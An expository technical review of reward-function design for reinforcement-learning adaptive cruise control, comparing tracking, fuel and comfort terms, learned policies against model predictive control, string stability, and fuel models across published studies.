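# Reward design for driving agents that balance tracking accuracy, fuel economy and ride comfort

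## The car-following task and how a reward trains a controller

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen distance from the car ahead. Unlike ordinary cruise control, which holds one speed, ACC slows the car when its sensors detect a slower vehicle in the lane and lets it speed up again when the road clears. Conventional ACC computes the car's acceleration from a fixed formula or an on-board optimisation. Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator, without being shown the right acceleration. After each action, a formula called the reward function gives the network a number, and training adjusts the network to increase the total of these numbers.

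The reward for a car that follows another car usually combines scores for how accurately the car keeps its distance and speed (tracking), how much fuel it burns and how smooth the ride is, with an added penalty for danger. Tracking, fuel economy and comfort conflict, so the reward function also sets how many metres of distance error count as much as a litre of fuel, sometimes without anyone considering it.

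### The task

Yi, Xu and Wang (2026), in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, distinguish two states of driving in a single lane. In free motion, no vehicle ahead affects the car, so it can hold its preferred speed. In car-following, the vehicle ahead (the leader) limits what the car can do, and the controller must choose the next acceleration at every time step.

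The controller chooses its action based on the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead, the relative speed and often an acceleration. Tayab, Li and colleagues (2026) use the first three in *A Multi-Objective Adaptive Car-Following Framework for Autonomous Connected Vehicles*, and their network outputs an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² every 0.1 s.

A second, lower-level controller turns the upper controller's desired acceleration into throttle and brake commands. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, built one for a simulated Toyota Prius plug-in hybrid. One part of it adds the force needed to overcome air drag and rolling resistance. The other part compares the car's actual acceleration with the desired one and corrects the difference. The learned truck controller in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based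 Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) doesn't have this split and sets engine torque and gear directly.

With the engine and brakes out of the way, the upper controller's problem becomes small. Lin and colleagues ask for a constant time gap of 1 s plus a fixed standstill distance, so at 25 m/s (90 km/h) the car should stay 25 m behind the leader plus that margin. The gap error is the actual distance minus the desired one; it is negative when the car is too close. Three equations then describe the whole task:

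- rate of change of gap error = speed difference − time gap × own acceleration
- rate of change of speed difference = leader's acceleration − own acceleration
- rate of change of own acceleration = (commanded − actual acceleration) / 0.1 s

The last line says that the car reaches a commanded acceleration with a lag of about a tenth of a second.

### Learning from a reward

The rule that maps measurements to an action is the policy. In this field it is nearly always a neural network, and a small one will do: Lin and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units each. A training run consists of many short drives, or episodes. At each time step *t* the policy picks an acceleration, the simulator moves both cars forward, and the reward function returns a number *r*ₜ. Training tries to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of these numbers over the drive:

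return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.99 with steps of 0.1 s, so a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. If a braking manoeuvre increases the reward only after a minute, that increase has almost no effect on what the agent learns.

Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Tayab and colleagues also use, trains two networks together. The critic learns to estimate the return that will follow a given action in a given situation. The actor is the policy, and each update shifts its output towards actions for which the critic estimates a higher return. The procedure's only knowledge of driving comes from the simulator and the reward function.

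It is therefore important to distinguish the true reward, which scores what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which is the formula the agent learns to maximise even where the two differ. Lin and colleagues, for example, penalise the size of the commanded acceleration as a stand-in for energy use, and they acknowledge that a fuller model would include the cost of fuel and battery charge. Under their proxy, a car cruising steadily at 130 km/h receives no energy penalty, although air drag makes it use a good deal of energy.

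### Three scores and a penalty

Most rewards for this task are variations on one form:

*r* = −(*w*₁ × tracking error + *w*₂ × fuel use + *w*₃ × discomfort) − safety penalty

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each score counts toward the reward. Designers from control engineering reverse the reward's sign and call it a cost function.

Lin and colleagues use a simple formula without the safety penalty. At each step, they add the absolute values of the gap error divided by 15 m, the commanded acceleration divided by 3 m/s², and the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) divided by 50 m/s³, each with a weight of one third. A gap error of 1.5 m, a command of 0.3 m/s² and a jerk of 5 m/s³ therefore each add the same amount to the total. Lin and colleagues say they chose equal weights "without a specific purpose", which was reasonable because they wanted to compare two ways of minimising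 a cost, and any sensible cost would do. The reward in *Partially Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Control Strategy* (2020) instead combines a car-following cost, which includes a penalty for hard acceleration, with an energy cost. Both have adjustable weights, and a separate penalty covers safety.

The three aims come from older work on model predictive control (MPC), a method that repeatedly uses a vehicle model to predict a few seconds ahead and chooses the action that minimises a cost function. *Model Predictive Multi-Objective Vehicular Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2011) used a quadratic cost for a heavy truck that combined tracking error, fuel consumption and departure from the way human drivers follow. It treated ride comfort as a constraint instead of a cost term, along with rear-end safety and the range of distances a driver would tolerate. Constraints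 are limits that the optimiser has to respect while it minimises the cost. Strict limits can leave it with no solution, for instance when another car cuts in too close, so Li and colleagues softened them.

In *Multi-Objective Adaptive Cruise Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a learned controller, using tracking accuracy, riding comfort and fuel economy as the three indexes. Comfort moved from the constraints into the reward, and safety became a penalty for violations. In simulated car-following scenarios and medium-speed driving cycles, their system performed better overall than a cascade PID controller. A PID controller responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and a cascade feeds the output of one such controller into the next. The comparison is a mild test because an ordinary PID controller isn't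 designed to save fuel. Like Lin and colleagues, they also trained their policy behind a leader moving at constant speed, so neither policy had encountered a braking leader before testing.

When a safety limit is only a penalty in the reward, the agent learns to avoid dangerous actions by taking them during training, and nothing prevents it from taking them afterward. *Safety Filtering* includes a truck controller trained this way for comparison, but concedes that the approach is not practical for safety-critical systems. Its alternative is a filter that corrects unsafe commands before they reach the vehicle. In simulation, the two versions had equivalent fuel economy and car-following performance, so the stricter protection did not measurably worsen either. Tayab and colleagues keep a penalty and add a fixed rule that brakes the car at 3 m/s², whatever the network proposes, whenever the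 distance falls below a computed stopping distance. The rule was triggered in 2.14% of cases, so their result of zero collisions reflects the network and the rule together.

### Why the three aims conflict

A follower that copies its leader closely has to repeat the leader's braking. Suppose the leader slows from 25 to 20 m/s over five seconds, then returns to 25 m/s over the next five. A 1,500 kg follower that does the same loses about 169 kJ of kinetic energy, most of it as heat in the brakes, and its engine has to supply that energy again. Its passengers feel both the braking and the acceleration. A gentler follower could slow only to 22.5 m/s over the same ten seconds. It would lose about 89 kJ and brake half as hard, but it would end up 12.5 m closer to the leader, which is half the 25 m required for a one-second time gap at 25 m/s. It would then have to drive slightly slower for a while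 to restore the gap.

In this example, fuel economy and comfort improve together, but both conflict with accurate tracking. Safety limits how gently the driver can respond, because a gentle response uses up distance the driver would need if the leader kept braking. These goals conflict little when the leader holds a steady speed, and *Model predictive control of multi-objective adaptive cruise system based on extension theory* (2023) accordingly calls car-following performance and ride comfort contradictory only under certain working conditions.

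Wei and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Vision-Based Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw the conflict between gap keeping and smooth speed in a learned controller that worked from camera images. Depending on the reward function, the controller did better at one or the other than radar-based ACC or a human driver in a simulator.

Part of the conflict, though, comes from the follower's lack of information about the leader's future speed. If the leader will speed up again in five seconds, a follower with that information can skip the braking altogether. Turri, Kim and colleagues, in *A model predictive controller for non-cooperative eco-platooning*, built an energy-saving ACC that uses the leader's future trajectory to avoid unnecessary braking. It used less fuel than ordinary ACC designs in simulations and experiments. Path following, where a car tracks a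 planned route instead of a leader, provides similar evidence. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, gave a learned policy for an electric car a preview of the path and a reward for energy. The policy closed 76% of its gap to MPC in energy recovered through braking, and its tracking error fell from 0.459 to 0.314 m. A car in traffic rarely gets such a preview unless the leader transmits its planned motion.

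### Learned policies against model predictive control

An MPC controller can minimise the same cost that a learned policy trains on, and it needs no training. The usual argument against it is computing load, since it has to solve an optimisation problem at every time step while driving. Yi and colleagues make this argument, but they go too far in adding that MPC applies only to convex problems, meaning those without misleading local optima. Sabaa and Emam run MPC on a nonlinear vehicle model and compile the code to meet real-time limits.

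Lin and colleagues made the most careful comparison of a learned policy with MPC for ACC. Both controllers used the same three-equation model and the same cost function, except that MPC did not need the discount factor. As a benchmark, a solver computed the lowest-cost control sequence for each whole episode at once. Training took a million time steps, or 37 minutes on a desktop computer, and they kept the best policy from three runs. Over 75 starting situations like those in training, the learned policy's cost was 5.8% above the benchmark, while MPC with a five-second horizon came within 0.1% of it. In cut-ins, where the car starts 10 to 20 m too close and so outside the range of the training data, the learned policy's excess rose to 17.2% and MPC's stayed at zero. In one test episode, the policy needed 0.7 s of computing time and MPC needed between 65.8 and 181.7 s, depending on the horizon.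 Both ran in Python, not in the compiled code a car would use.

The ranking reversed when the model was wrong. Lin and colleagues next tested both controllers in a detailed simulation of the Prius, following a lead vehicle that drove standard drive cycles. The simulation included a control delay of 0.2 s that neither controller had in its model.

| Drive cycle | Gap error, learned (m) | Gap error, MPC (m) | Jerk, learned (m/s³) | Jerk, MPC (m/s³) | Extra cost of MPC |
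|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWFET (highway) | −0.9 to 0.7 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −2.8 to 2.2 | −13.7 to 9.9 | 52.2% |
| FTP-75 (city) | −1.3 to 7.4 | −0.8 to 1.4 | −6.8 to 13.7 | −24.0 to 20.8 | 7.5% |
| US06 (aggressive) | −2.2 to 27.2 | −1.2 to 21.8 | −22.6 to 11.1 | −31.3 to 19.3 | 22.2% |

MPC kept closer to the target gap on every cycle, but with more jerk. It would probably have scored best on all three if only gap error had counted. The MPC was a simple one, as Lin and colleagues say. Other versions allow for model errors, and an engineer who knows about a delay of 0.2 s can include it in the model.

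Newer results do not settle the matter. In simulations on highD, a set of German motorway trajectories filmed by drone, Tayab and colleagues report that their learned controller beat MPC on every measure. Its average jerk was 0.12 m/s³ against 0.18 for MPC, and its average time to collision (the distance to the leader divided by the closing speed) was 8.45 s against 5.67. The fuel result is hard to use because they put the saving at 5.4% in one place and 12% in another, while their consumption figures, 5.8 and 6.3 litres per 100 km, differ by 8%. Their MPC also minimised a different cost from the one in the learned controller's reward, and its horizon was only 2 s. Horizon length can matter a great deal. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, MPC's cost was about fifteen times the benchmark's with a horizon of 2.5 s and only 2.2% above it with 2.8 s, although they found the change less abrupt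 under a quadratic cost like the one Tayab and colleagues used.

The ranking changed again when Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested PID, MPC and adaptive dynamic programming, a close relative of reinforcement learning, on a real car in *Investigation on multi-objective following control algorithm for vehicle adaptive cruise control*. The team appears to include three of the four people who wrote the 2022 learned ACC paper. MPC controlled best and handled disturbances best, but it left very little spare computing capacity. They recommend the learning-type method where computing power is scarce and control demands are modest. That is a narrower case for learned control than the simulations suggest, and it may be narrower still if MPC runs fast enough. Tayab and colleagues report that their network takes 12.5 ms per step and is about 3.6 times faster than their MPC, so the MPC takes roughly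 45 ms, well within a control step of 0.1 s.

Yi and colleagues point out that, without an explicit mathematical model, it is also hard to prove that a learned policy is string stable, meaning that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car down a line. Their network therefore chooses three parameters of a simple linear controller instead of the acceleration itself, and their method corrects any choice that fails the stability condition.

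An engineer who dislikes how an MPC car drives can change a weight or tighten a limit, and the controller will use the new value in its next optimisation. With an ordinary learned policy, the preferences are built into the trained network, so changing a weight requires retraining. The designer must also include any limit in the reward or enforce it with a filter or fixed rule outside the network.

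## Scoring tracking accuracy

Before a reward can score the gap error, the designer has to choose the desired distance. The simplest rule is a fixed number of metres at every speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, trace the case against that rule to the mid-1990s, when studies showed that a line of cars keeping fixed distances is unstable. Most ACC systems, like the one Lin and colleagues trained, keep a constant time gap instead:

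desired distance = standstill distance + time gap × own speed

*Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (Hart, Okhrin and Treiber, 2021) uses a standstill distance of 2 m and a time gap of 1.5 s. The desired distance is then 9.5 m at 5 m/s, 24.5 m at 15 m/s and 39.5 m at 25 m/s. A car doing 15 m/s at a distance of 23 m has a gap error of −1.5 m. If it slows by 1 m/s, the desired distance drops by 1.5 m and the error disappears before the actual distance has changed.

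Human drivers usually keep a time gap of 1 to 2 s, and the ACC standard ISO 15622 gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2 s. Some rewards score the time gap instead of the distance, which works on a motorway but not in a queue. A car moving at 0.1 m/s, 2 m behind its leader, is at the right distance but has a time gap of 20 s, so it would score very badly. For this reason, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) score distance in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*.

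### The shape of the error term

The designer also has to decide how the reward falls as the gap error *e* grows. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, compare the two most common shapes, with the error divided by 15 m in both:

- squared error: −(*e* / 15)²
- absolute error: −|*e* / 15|

The slope of the curve matters most because it determines how much reward the agent gains for each metre of improvement. With squared error, the slope is 0.13 per metre when the car is 15 m off and only 0.0013 per metre when it is 15 cm off. With absolute error, it is 0.067 per metre everywhere. Squared error therefore gives a stronger incentive than absolute error only when the car is more than 7.5 m off.

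Hart and colleagues give a positive reward that peaks at the desired distance. When the car is too close, the reward follows a bell curve whose width is half the desired distance:

exp(−½ × (*e* / (0.5 × desired distance))²)

When the car is too far from the one ahead, the reward falls in a straight line to zero at a time gap of about 15 s. At 15 m/s, the reward falls by about 0.005 per metre on this line, compared with 0.05 on the steepest part of the bell curve. Hart and colleagues chose the shallow line so that the agent would not race to close a large gap and then have to brake late. Their printed formula keeps the bell curve as a multiplier on the far side, which contradicts their description of a straight line. At 15 m/s and a distance of 60 m, the straight line gives a reward of 0.83 and the printed formula gives 0.01. Li and Okhrin (2021) reprint the same formula in *Modified DDPG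 car-following model with a real-world human driving experience with CARLA* for an agent they trained in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics.

Shi, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following*, take their curve from human driving. Their reward is the density of a log-normal distribution that earlier researchers fitted to recorded headways:

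1 / (*h*σ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln *h* − μ)² / 2σ²), with μ = 0.4226 and σ = 0.4365

Here *h* is the time headway, which includes the length of the leading car, so it is slightly longer than the time gap. The reward peaks at 0.659 when the headway is 1.26 s.

Kumar and colleagues score distance with a wider log-normal curve (σ = 1). They divide the curve by its peak value so a perfect gap earns 1 at every speed. Otherwise, the peak would shrink as the desired distance grew, and a perfect gap at 5 m/s would earn 2.6 times as much as one at 15 m/s. The agent could then raise its reward by driving slowly.

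The table shows the unweighted reward that a car at 15 m/s loses when the desired distance is 24.5 m. The curve from Shi and colleagues is rescaled to have a peak of 1 and the same desired distance.

| Actual distance | Squared error | Absolute error | Bell curve with line (Hart and colleagues) | Log-normal (Shi and colleagues) | Log-normal (Kumar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (contact) | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
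| 12.25 m | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 23 m | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 49 m | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 98 m | 24.0 | 4.90 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

With a desired distance of 24.5 m, squared and absolute error penalise touching the leader as much as following it at 49 m. Kumar and colleagues chose the log-normal curve because it falls more steeply on the near side. It does so per metre, but it still gives the same reward at half the desired distance as at double, although at 15 m/s the time gap is 0.8 s at half and more than 3 s at double. Only the curve that Hart and colleagues describe gives a clearly lower reward for the short gap, and it still gives the agent 14% of the maximum at contact. All of these rewards therefore need a separate safety term.

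The curves also differ for a car that has fallen far behind. With squared error, a distance of 98 m gives a penalty of 24, enough to outweigh almost any penalty for harsh acceleration. The narrow log-normal curve has the opposite problem because it is almost flat at long distances. Closing the gap from four times the target distance to three times adds only 0.04 to the reward.

### Small errors that persist

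Wang and colleagues tested how the slope near zero affects a learned controller. They used nearly the same three-equation model and equal weights as Lin and colleagues, with the leader at constant speed. The follower started 5 m too far back while the leader was pulling away at 5 m/s, and each training episode lasted 60 s. They trained one DDPG agent on squared terms and another on absolute terms, and compared both with the best solution a numerical optimiser could find.

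| Reward | Final gap error, learned policy | Final gap error, optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.27 m | 0.00000045 m |
| Absolute | 0.0029 m | 0.0000000011 m |
| Squared + integral, summed from a set time | 0.0073 m | – |
| Squared + integral, gradually weighted | 0.0092 m | – |

The lasting error comes from learning rather than from the squared formula, since the optimiser removed it almost completely. At 0.27 m, the weighted tracking penalty is about 0.0001 per time step, or roughly 0.05 over 50 s, in an episode whose total cost is 9.24. The critic would have to detect that difference before the policy could improve. With absolute error, the penalty at 0.27 m would be 0.006 per step, or about 3 over 50 s.

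The agent trained on absolute terms drove less smoothly, with sharp peaks in jerk. Wang and colleagues treat this as a drawback of absolute-value rewards in general, but they changed the tracking, control and jerk terms together. An absolute penalty on jerk is the same for one large jolt as for ten jolts a tenth of the size, whereas a squared penalty is ten times larger for the single large jolt. The jolts may therefore come from the jerk term, and a reward with absolute tracking error and squared jerk, which Wang and colleagues did not test, might avoid them.

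Their own remedy borrows from the PID controller, which removes lasting errors by responding to their accumulated sum. They keep the squared reward and add a penalty on the accumulated gap error:

integral penalty = *w* × (sum of |*e*| / 60)²

Summing the error from the start of the episode slowed training and sometimes kept it from converging, because the large errors of the initial approach dominated the total. One version therefore starts the sum after 125 steps, or 12.5 s. The other counts every error but gives early ones very little weight. With the first version, an error of 0.27 m that lasts 100 steps adds up to 27 m and adds a penalty of 0.02 per step, nearly 200 times the ordinary tracking penalty. Both versions cut the final error to under a centimetre without large peaks in jerk.

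It is less clear how the method would work in traffic. Its sum of absolute values can only grow, whereas the sum in a PID controller falls when the error changes sign. The agent also doesn't observe the sum, so it can receive different rewards in situations that look identical to it. If the leader keeps changing speed, there is no obvious moment to start the sum. The problem itself is also modest, since 27 cm is about 1% of a typical following distance, and the learned controller of Lin and colleagues was at times 27 m off its target behind an aggressive leader.

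### String stability

Accurate tracking by one car can make driving worse for the cars behind it. Suppose a leader slows by 2.7 m/s (6 mph) and its follower makes the same change two seconds later. The distance between them shrinks by 5.4 m. Under a fixed-distance rule, the follower has to recover all 5.4 m, so it must drive more slowly than the leader for a while. The next car then has to react to a larger drop in speed, and the drop can keep growing from car to car.

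A time gap reduces the problem because the desired distance shrinks as the car slows. With a time gap of 0.8 s, the desired distance shrinks by 2.2 m, so the follower has 3.2 m to recover. With a gap of two seconds or more, the follower has nothing to recover. The tracking term rewards the follower for recovering those 3.2 m quickly. A follower that waited until the leader sped up again would cause less disturbance behind it but earn less reward.

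In a string-stable line, such disturbances shrink. To work out when that happens, traffic researchers often describe an ACC car with a simple controller:

acceleration = *k*₁ × gap error + *k*₂ × speed difference

For this controller, the stability condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give works out as follows, where *T* is the time gap and the car reacts without delay:

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

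A fixed-distance rule has *T* = 0, so the left side is zero and no choice of *k*₁ and *k*₂ can make the line stable. A longer time gap and a stronger reaction to the speed difference both help stabilize the line.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, fitted a model of this controller, with an added sensor delay, to seven 2018 production cars from two makes. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and tested each car at its shortest and longest following settings. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings. With their fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between 0.3 and 0.9, far below 2 even before accounting for the delay.

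They then drove seven identical cars behind a leader at 50 mph, with ACC at its shortest setting. When the leader slowed to 44 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, and the system handed control back to the driver. The initial 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, so it probably understates the instability. However, the test used only one model of car at its least stable setting, and in simulation the disturbance grew much more slowly at the longest setting.

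In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) also found a 2015 luxury electric car string unstable, although a moderately long line of such cars could still damp some disturbances. Korbmacher and colleagues review later European experiments. In 2020, Makridis and colleagues measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 s in five ACC cars from four manufacturers, longer than many of the time gaps drivers can select. Ciuffo and colleagues found instability again with ten cars in 2021. In a larger collection of test data, short time gaps led to instability and long ones favoured stability.

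There is less evidence on energy. A study by He and colleagues followed a five-car line in real traffic, with ACC controlling the middle three cars, and found that ACC worsened both stability and energy efficiency. Korbmacher and colleagues report that result without a figure, but the eight-car test gives some idea of the scale. A 1,500 kg car loses about 85 kJ of kinetic energy when it slows from 50 to 44 mph, as the leader did, and about 280 kJ when it slows from 50 to 25 mph, as the last car did, so the last car had to regain more than three times as much energy.

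Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the systems slow to respond. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because manufacturers don't publish their controllers. Human drivers are string unstable too, and Gunter and colleagues caution that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do. The cars in these tests are at least five years old, but more recent papers still treat the problem as current. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists string instability in commercial systems as an open gap, and *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting the motion of platoons, describes deployed ACC as not necessarily string stable.

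Cars that exchange data by radio can follow each other more closely because each one detects braking ahead sooner. In a four-car test by Milanés and Shladover (2014), ordinary adaptive cruise control was string unstable and the connected version was stable. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports a simulation in which a connected controller was string stable at time gaps above about 0.4 s.

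Learned controllers can damp disturbances too. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment in which the CIRCLES project tested a learned ACC controller within a fleet of 100 vehicles and found that it improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. In simulation, Hart and colleagues put five copies of their agent behind a leader, and the last car's acceleration varied least, although their reward contains no term for the cars behind. Their simulated cars reach a commanded acceleration instantly, which removes one of the delays that cause instability in real cars.

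Shi and colleagues, who also worked in simulation, reward the controller for the headway and safety of the car behind it as well as its own. Behind an oscillating leader, their best controller averaged a jerk of 0.057 m/s³, against 0.352 for a learned controller that considered only the car ahead. But the two controllers also trained under different schemes. When both used the same scheme, the one whose reward included the car behind had the higher jerk, 0.650, so the added reward terms cannot explain the improvement by themselves.

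### What the tracking term leaves out

The tracking score doesn't depend on whether the desired gap was a good choice. A car that holds a 0.8 s gap perfectly gets the same score as one that holds a 2.2 s gap perfectly. With 5 m cars and a standstill distance of 2 m, a lane moving at 25 m/s carries about 3,300 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 1,450 at the longer one. The choice also affects safety. Shi and colleagues used a safety score based on the logarithm of the time to collision. When they lowered the target headway from 1.26 to 0.8 s, the score of the learned controller that considered only the car ahead fell from 0.59 to −1.66.

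Human driving doesn't settle the choice either. Li and Okhrin used the reward from Hart and colleagues to score 24 minutes of recorded driving around Naples. About half of the drivers' actions earned at least 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, but a large share earned zero, which Li and Okhrin attributed to gaps beyond the upper limit. That limit is only 4 m at a standstill. When Hart and colleagues fitted a conventional driving model to one driver in the same recordings, they found a standstill distance of 4.9 m. Some of the zeros may therefore come from people waiting normally in a queue.

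The score also doesn't account for cut-ins. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Knoop and colleagues drove seven ACC cars for almost 500 km on public roads and struggled to keep them together because other drivers kept cutting in. If a 5 m car enters the middle of a 24.5 m gap, the follower's gap error jumps from zero to about −15 m and its squared penalty from zero to about 1, even though the follower did not cause the error. A shorter gap would discourage some drivers from cutting in but leave less room to brake when others do. The agents of Wang and Hart could not learn this trade-off because they trained behind a single leader with no other traffic.

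## Scoring fuel and energy use

Fuel use is harder to score than gap error. A simulator can compute gap error exactly from the positions of two cars, but fuel use depends on an engine or motor that many car-following simulators leave out. The designer therefore has to choose a formula that estimates energy use, usually from speed and acceleration, and the formula affects which driving styles earn a high reward.

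### Where the energy goes

A car uses energy to push air aside, to overcome the rolling resistance of its tyres and to gain speed. On a flat road, the force at the wheels is:

force = mass × acceleration + ½ × air density × drag coefficient × frontal area × speed² + mass × *g* × rolling coefficient

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Multiplying the force by the speed gives the power.

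Sabaa and Emam simulate a 1,500 kg electric car with a drag coefficient of 0.30, a frontal area of 2.2 m² and a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.01. At a steady 25 m/s, air drag on this car is 253 N and rolling resistance is 147 N, so overcoming the total of 400 N takes 10 kW. If the car accelerates at only 0.5 m/s² from that speed, it needs another 750 N, and the power rises to 28.7 kW.

Driving steadily against a resistance of 400 N takes 400 kJ per kilometre, and the car's kinetic energy at 25 m/s is 469 kJ. Stopping once from that speed with friction brakes wastes as much energy as 1.2 km of steady driving uses. Because the leader sets the follower's average speed, the follower can do little to reduce drag by changing its speed, and it saves energy mainly by braking less.

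Slowing down does not always waste energy, however. At 25 m/s, drag and rolling resistance alone decelerate this car at 0.27 m/s². Any gentler deceleration still needs some engine power, and only a harder one needs the brakes.

### Formulas for energy use

The simplest proxy for energy use is a penalty on squared acceleration, which requires no data about the vehicle. A 1,500 kg car speeding up from 20 to 25 m/s gains 169 kJ of kinetic energy whether it takes five seconds or ten, but the total penalty is twice as large over five seconds. Speeding up from 5 to 10 m/s at the same rate gives the same penalty, although the car gains only 56 kJ. The penalty is also as large for braking as for speeding up, and it is zero at any steady speed. A penalty on throttle position would at least reflect the power needed to hold a high speed, but the same throttle opening burns more fuel at a higher engine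 speed, so the score would depend on the gear.

Several car-following rewards use a fuel model called VT-Micro instead. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EcoFollower*, give it in this form:

fuel per second = exp(Σᵢ Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ × speedⁱ × accelerationʲ), with *i* and *j* from 0 to 3

The sixteen coefficients *K*ᵢⱼ come from a regression on field data. In *Partially Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Control Strategy*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2020) use one set of coefficients for speeding up and another for slowing down, and limit speed and acceleration to fixed ranges before computing the fuel. These limits are sensible because the exponential of a cubic polynomial can become unrealistically large or small outside the range of the original data.

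VT-Micro responds to steady speed as well as acceleration, so it is a clear improvement on the squared penalty. But an exponential is always positive, so the model can't represent an engine that cuts its fuel supply while the car coasts in gear, or an electric car that recovers energy. In this form it also has no input for road slope, gear or the distance to the vehicle ahead.

An engineer modeling a single car can fit a simpler polynomial to measurements from it. The terms come from the force equation: speed, speed cubed, and acceleration times speed. Each coefficient has a physical meaning, but the fit holds only for that car's mass, engine and gear changes. It can also give negative fuel use during braking unless the designer sets a minimum.

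For an electric car, the natural measure is battery power. If the wheels need 10 kW and the drive is 90% efficient, the battery has to supply 11.1 kW. During braking, the motor works as a generator and returns some energy to the battery. Sabaa and Emam assume that 65% comes back, although in the model they use, this share depends on how hard the car brakes. Their printed battery formula multiplies by the drive efficiency where it should divide, but their reward uses power at the wheels, so the error does not affect it. Battery power also includes heating, cooling and electronics, which draw power even when the car is stopped.

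### Fuel per second and fuel per kilometre

VT-Micro gives fuel use per second, so a reward that adds up its output at every time step measures fuel used over a period. Drivers and fleet owners usually care about fuel used over a distance. The two measures can rank the same drives differently because an engine burns some fuel just to keep running.

For example, a petrol car with the same mass and drag as the electric one might burn 0.25 mL of fuel per second to keep its engine running, plus 0.1 mL for every kilojoule delivered to the wheels.

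| Steady speed | Power at the wheels | Fuel per second | Fuel per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 kW | 0.25 mL | – |
| 5 m/s | 0.8 kW | 0.33 mL | 66 mL |
| 15 m/s | 3.6 kW | 0.61 mL | 40 mL |
| 25 m/s | 10.0 kW | 1.25 mL | 50 mL |

Of the three moving speeds, 5 m/s uses the least fuel per second but the most per kilometre, because the engine runs longer to cover the distance. Standing still uses even less fuel per second, and Zhong and colleagues warn that an agent trained on fuel alone might not move.

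If the agent has to finish a fixed route, it cannot improve its fuel score by covering less distance, because the total fuel for the trip also measures fuel per kilometre. Dividing each step's fuel by the current speed instead would fail when the car stops, because the result becomes infinite. In car-following over a long drive, a tracking term that keeps the follower near its leader has a similar effect to a fixed route, but over a short drive the follower can still reduce its fuel per second by falling back.

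The choice of unit changes how large some published savings look. Shi, Zhou and colleagues simulated a line of 15 vehicles following recorded lead vehicles. When learned controllers replaced all the simulated human drivers, average fuel use per second fell by 8.14% and average speed rose by 3.87%, which implies a fuel saving of about 11.6% per kilometre.

### What a fuel term changes

Shi, Zhou and colleagues also trained their controllers with and without the fuel term, keeping the rest of the reward the same. Behind a leader in stop-and-go traffic, the version with the fuel term used less fuel, accelerated more gently and damped the leader's speed changes more strongly. But it tracked less accurately, with a gap error between −1.4 and 1.5 m, compared with −0.8 to 0.6 m without the fuel term.

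This trade-off is expected, and an error of 1.5 m matters little at ordinary following distances. But the test doesn't show that the agent needed a fuel model. The reward already penalised squared acceleration for comfort, and Shi, Zhou and colleagues attribute the smoother driving to the link between fuel use and acceleration. A larger weight on squared acceleration might have had much the same effect, but they didn't test one.

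Smoother driving also saves fuel for cars further back in the line. In 333 simulated runs behind recorded human drivers, average fuel use fell from 1.23 mL/s for the leader to 0.88 mL/s for the fifth controlled car, a drop of 28%. The drop per kilometre should be similar because the cars follow one another at nearly the same average speed.

EcoFollower is a more direct attempt to train a car-following agent to save fuel. Zhong and colleagues used 1,341 recorded car-following events from a congested Californian motorway, where the average speed was about 8 m/s. Their reward adds four equally weighted terms: fuel use estimated with the VT-Micro model, jerk, a log-normal score for time headway, and a penalty when the time to collision falls below 4 s. They trained a DDPG agent on 70% of the events and tested it on the other 403.

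| | Fuel per second | Average jerk | Average time headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.96 mL | 0.676 m/s³ | 1.476 s |
| EcoFollower | 0.86 mL | 0.377 m/s³ | 1.393 s |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.87 mL | 1.187 m/s³ | 0.503 s |

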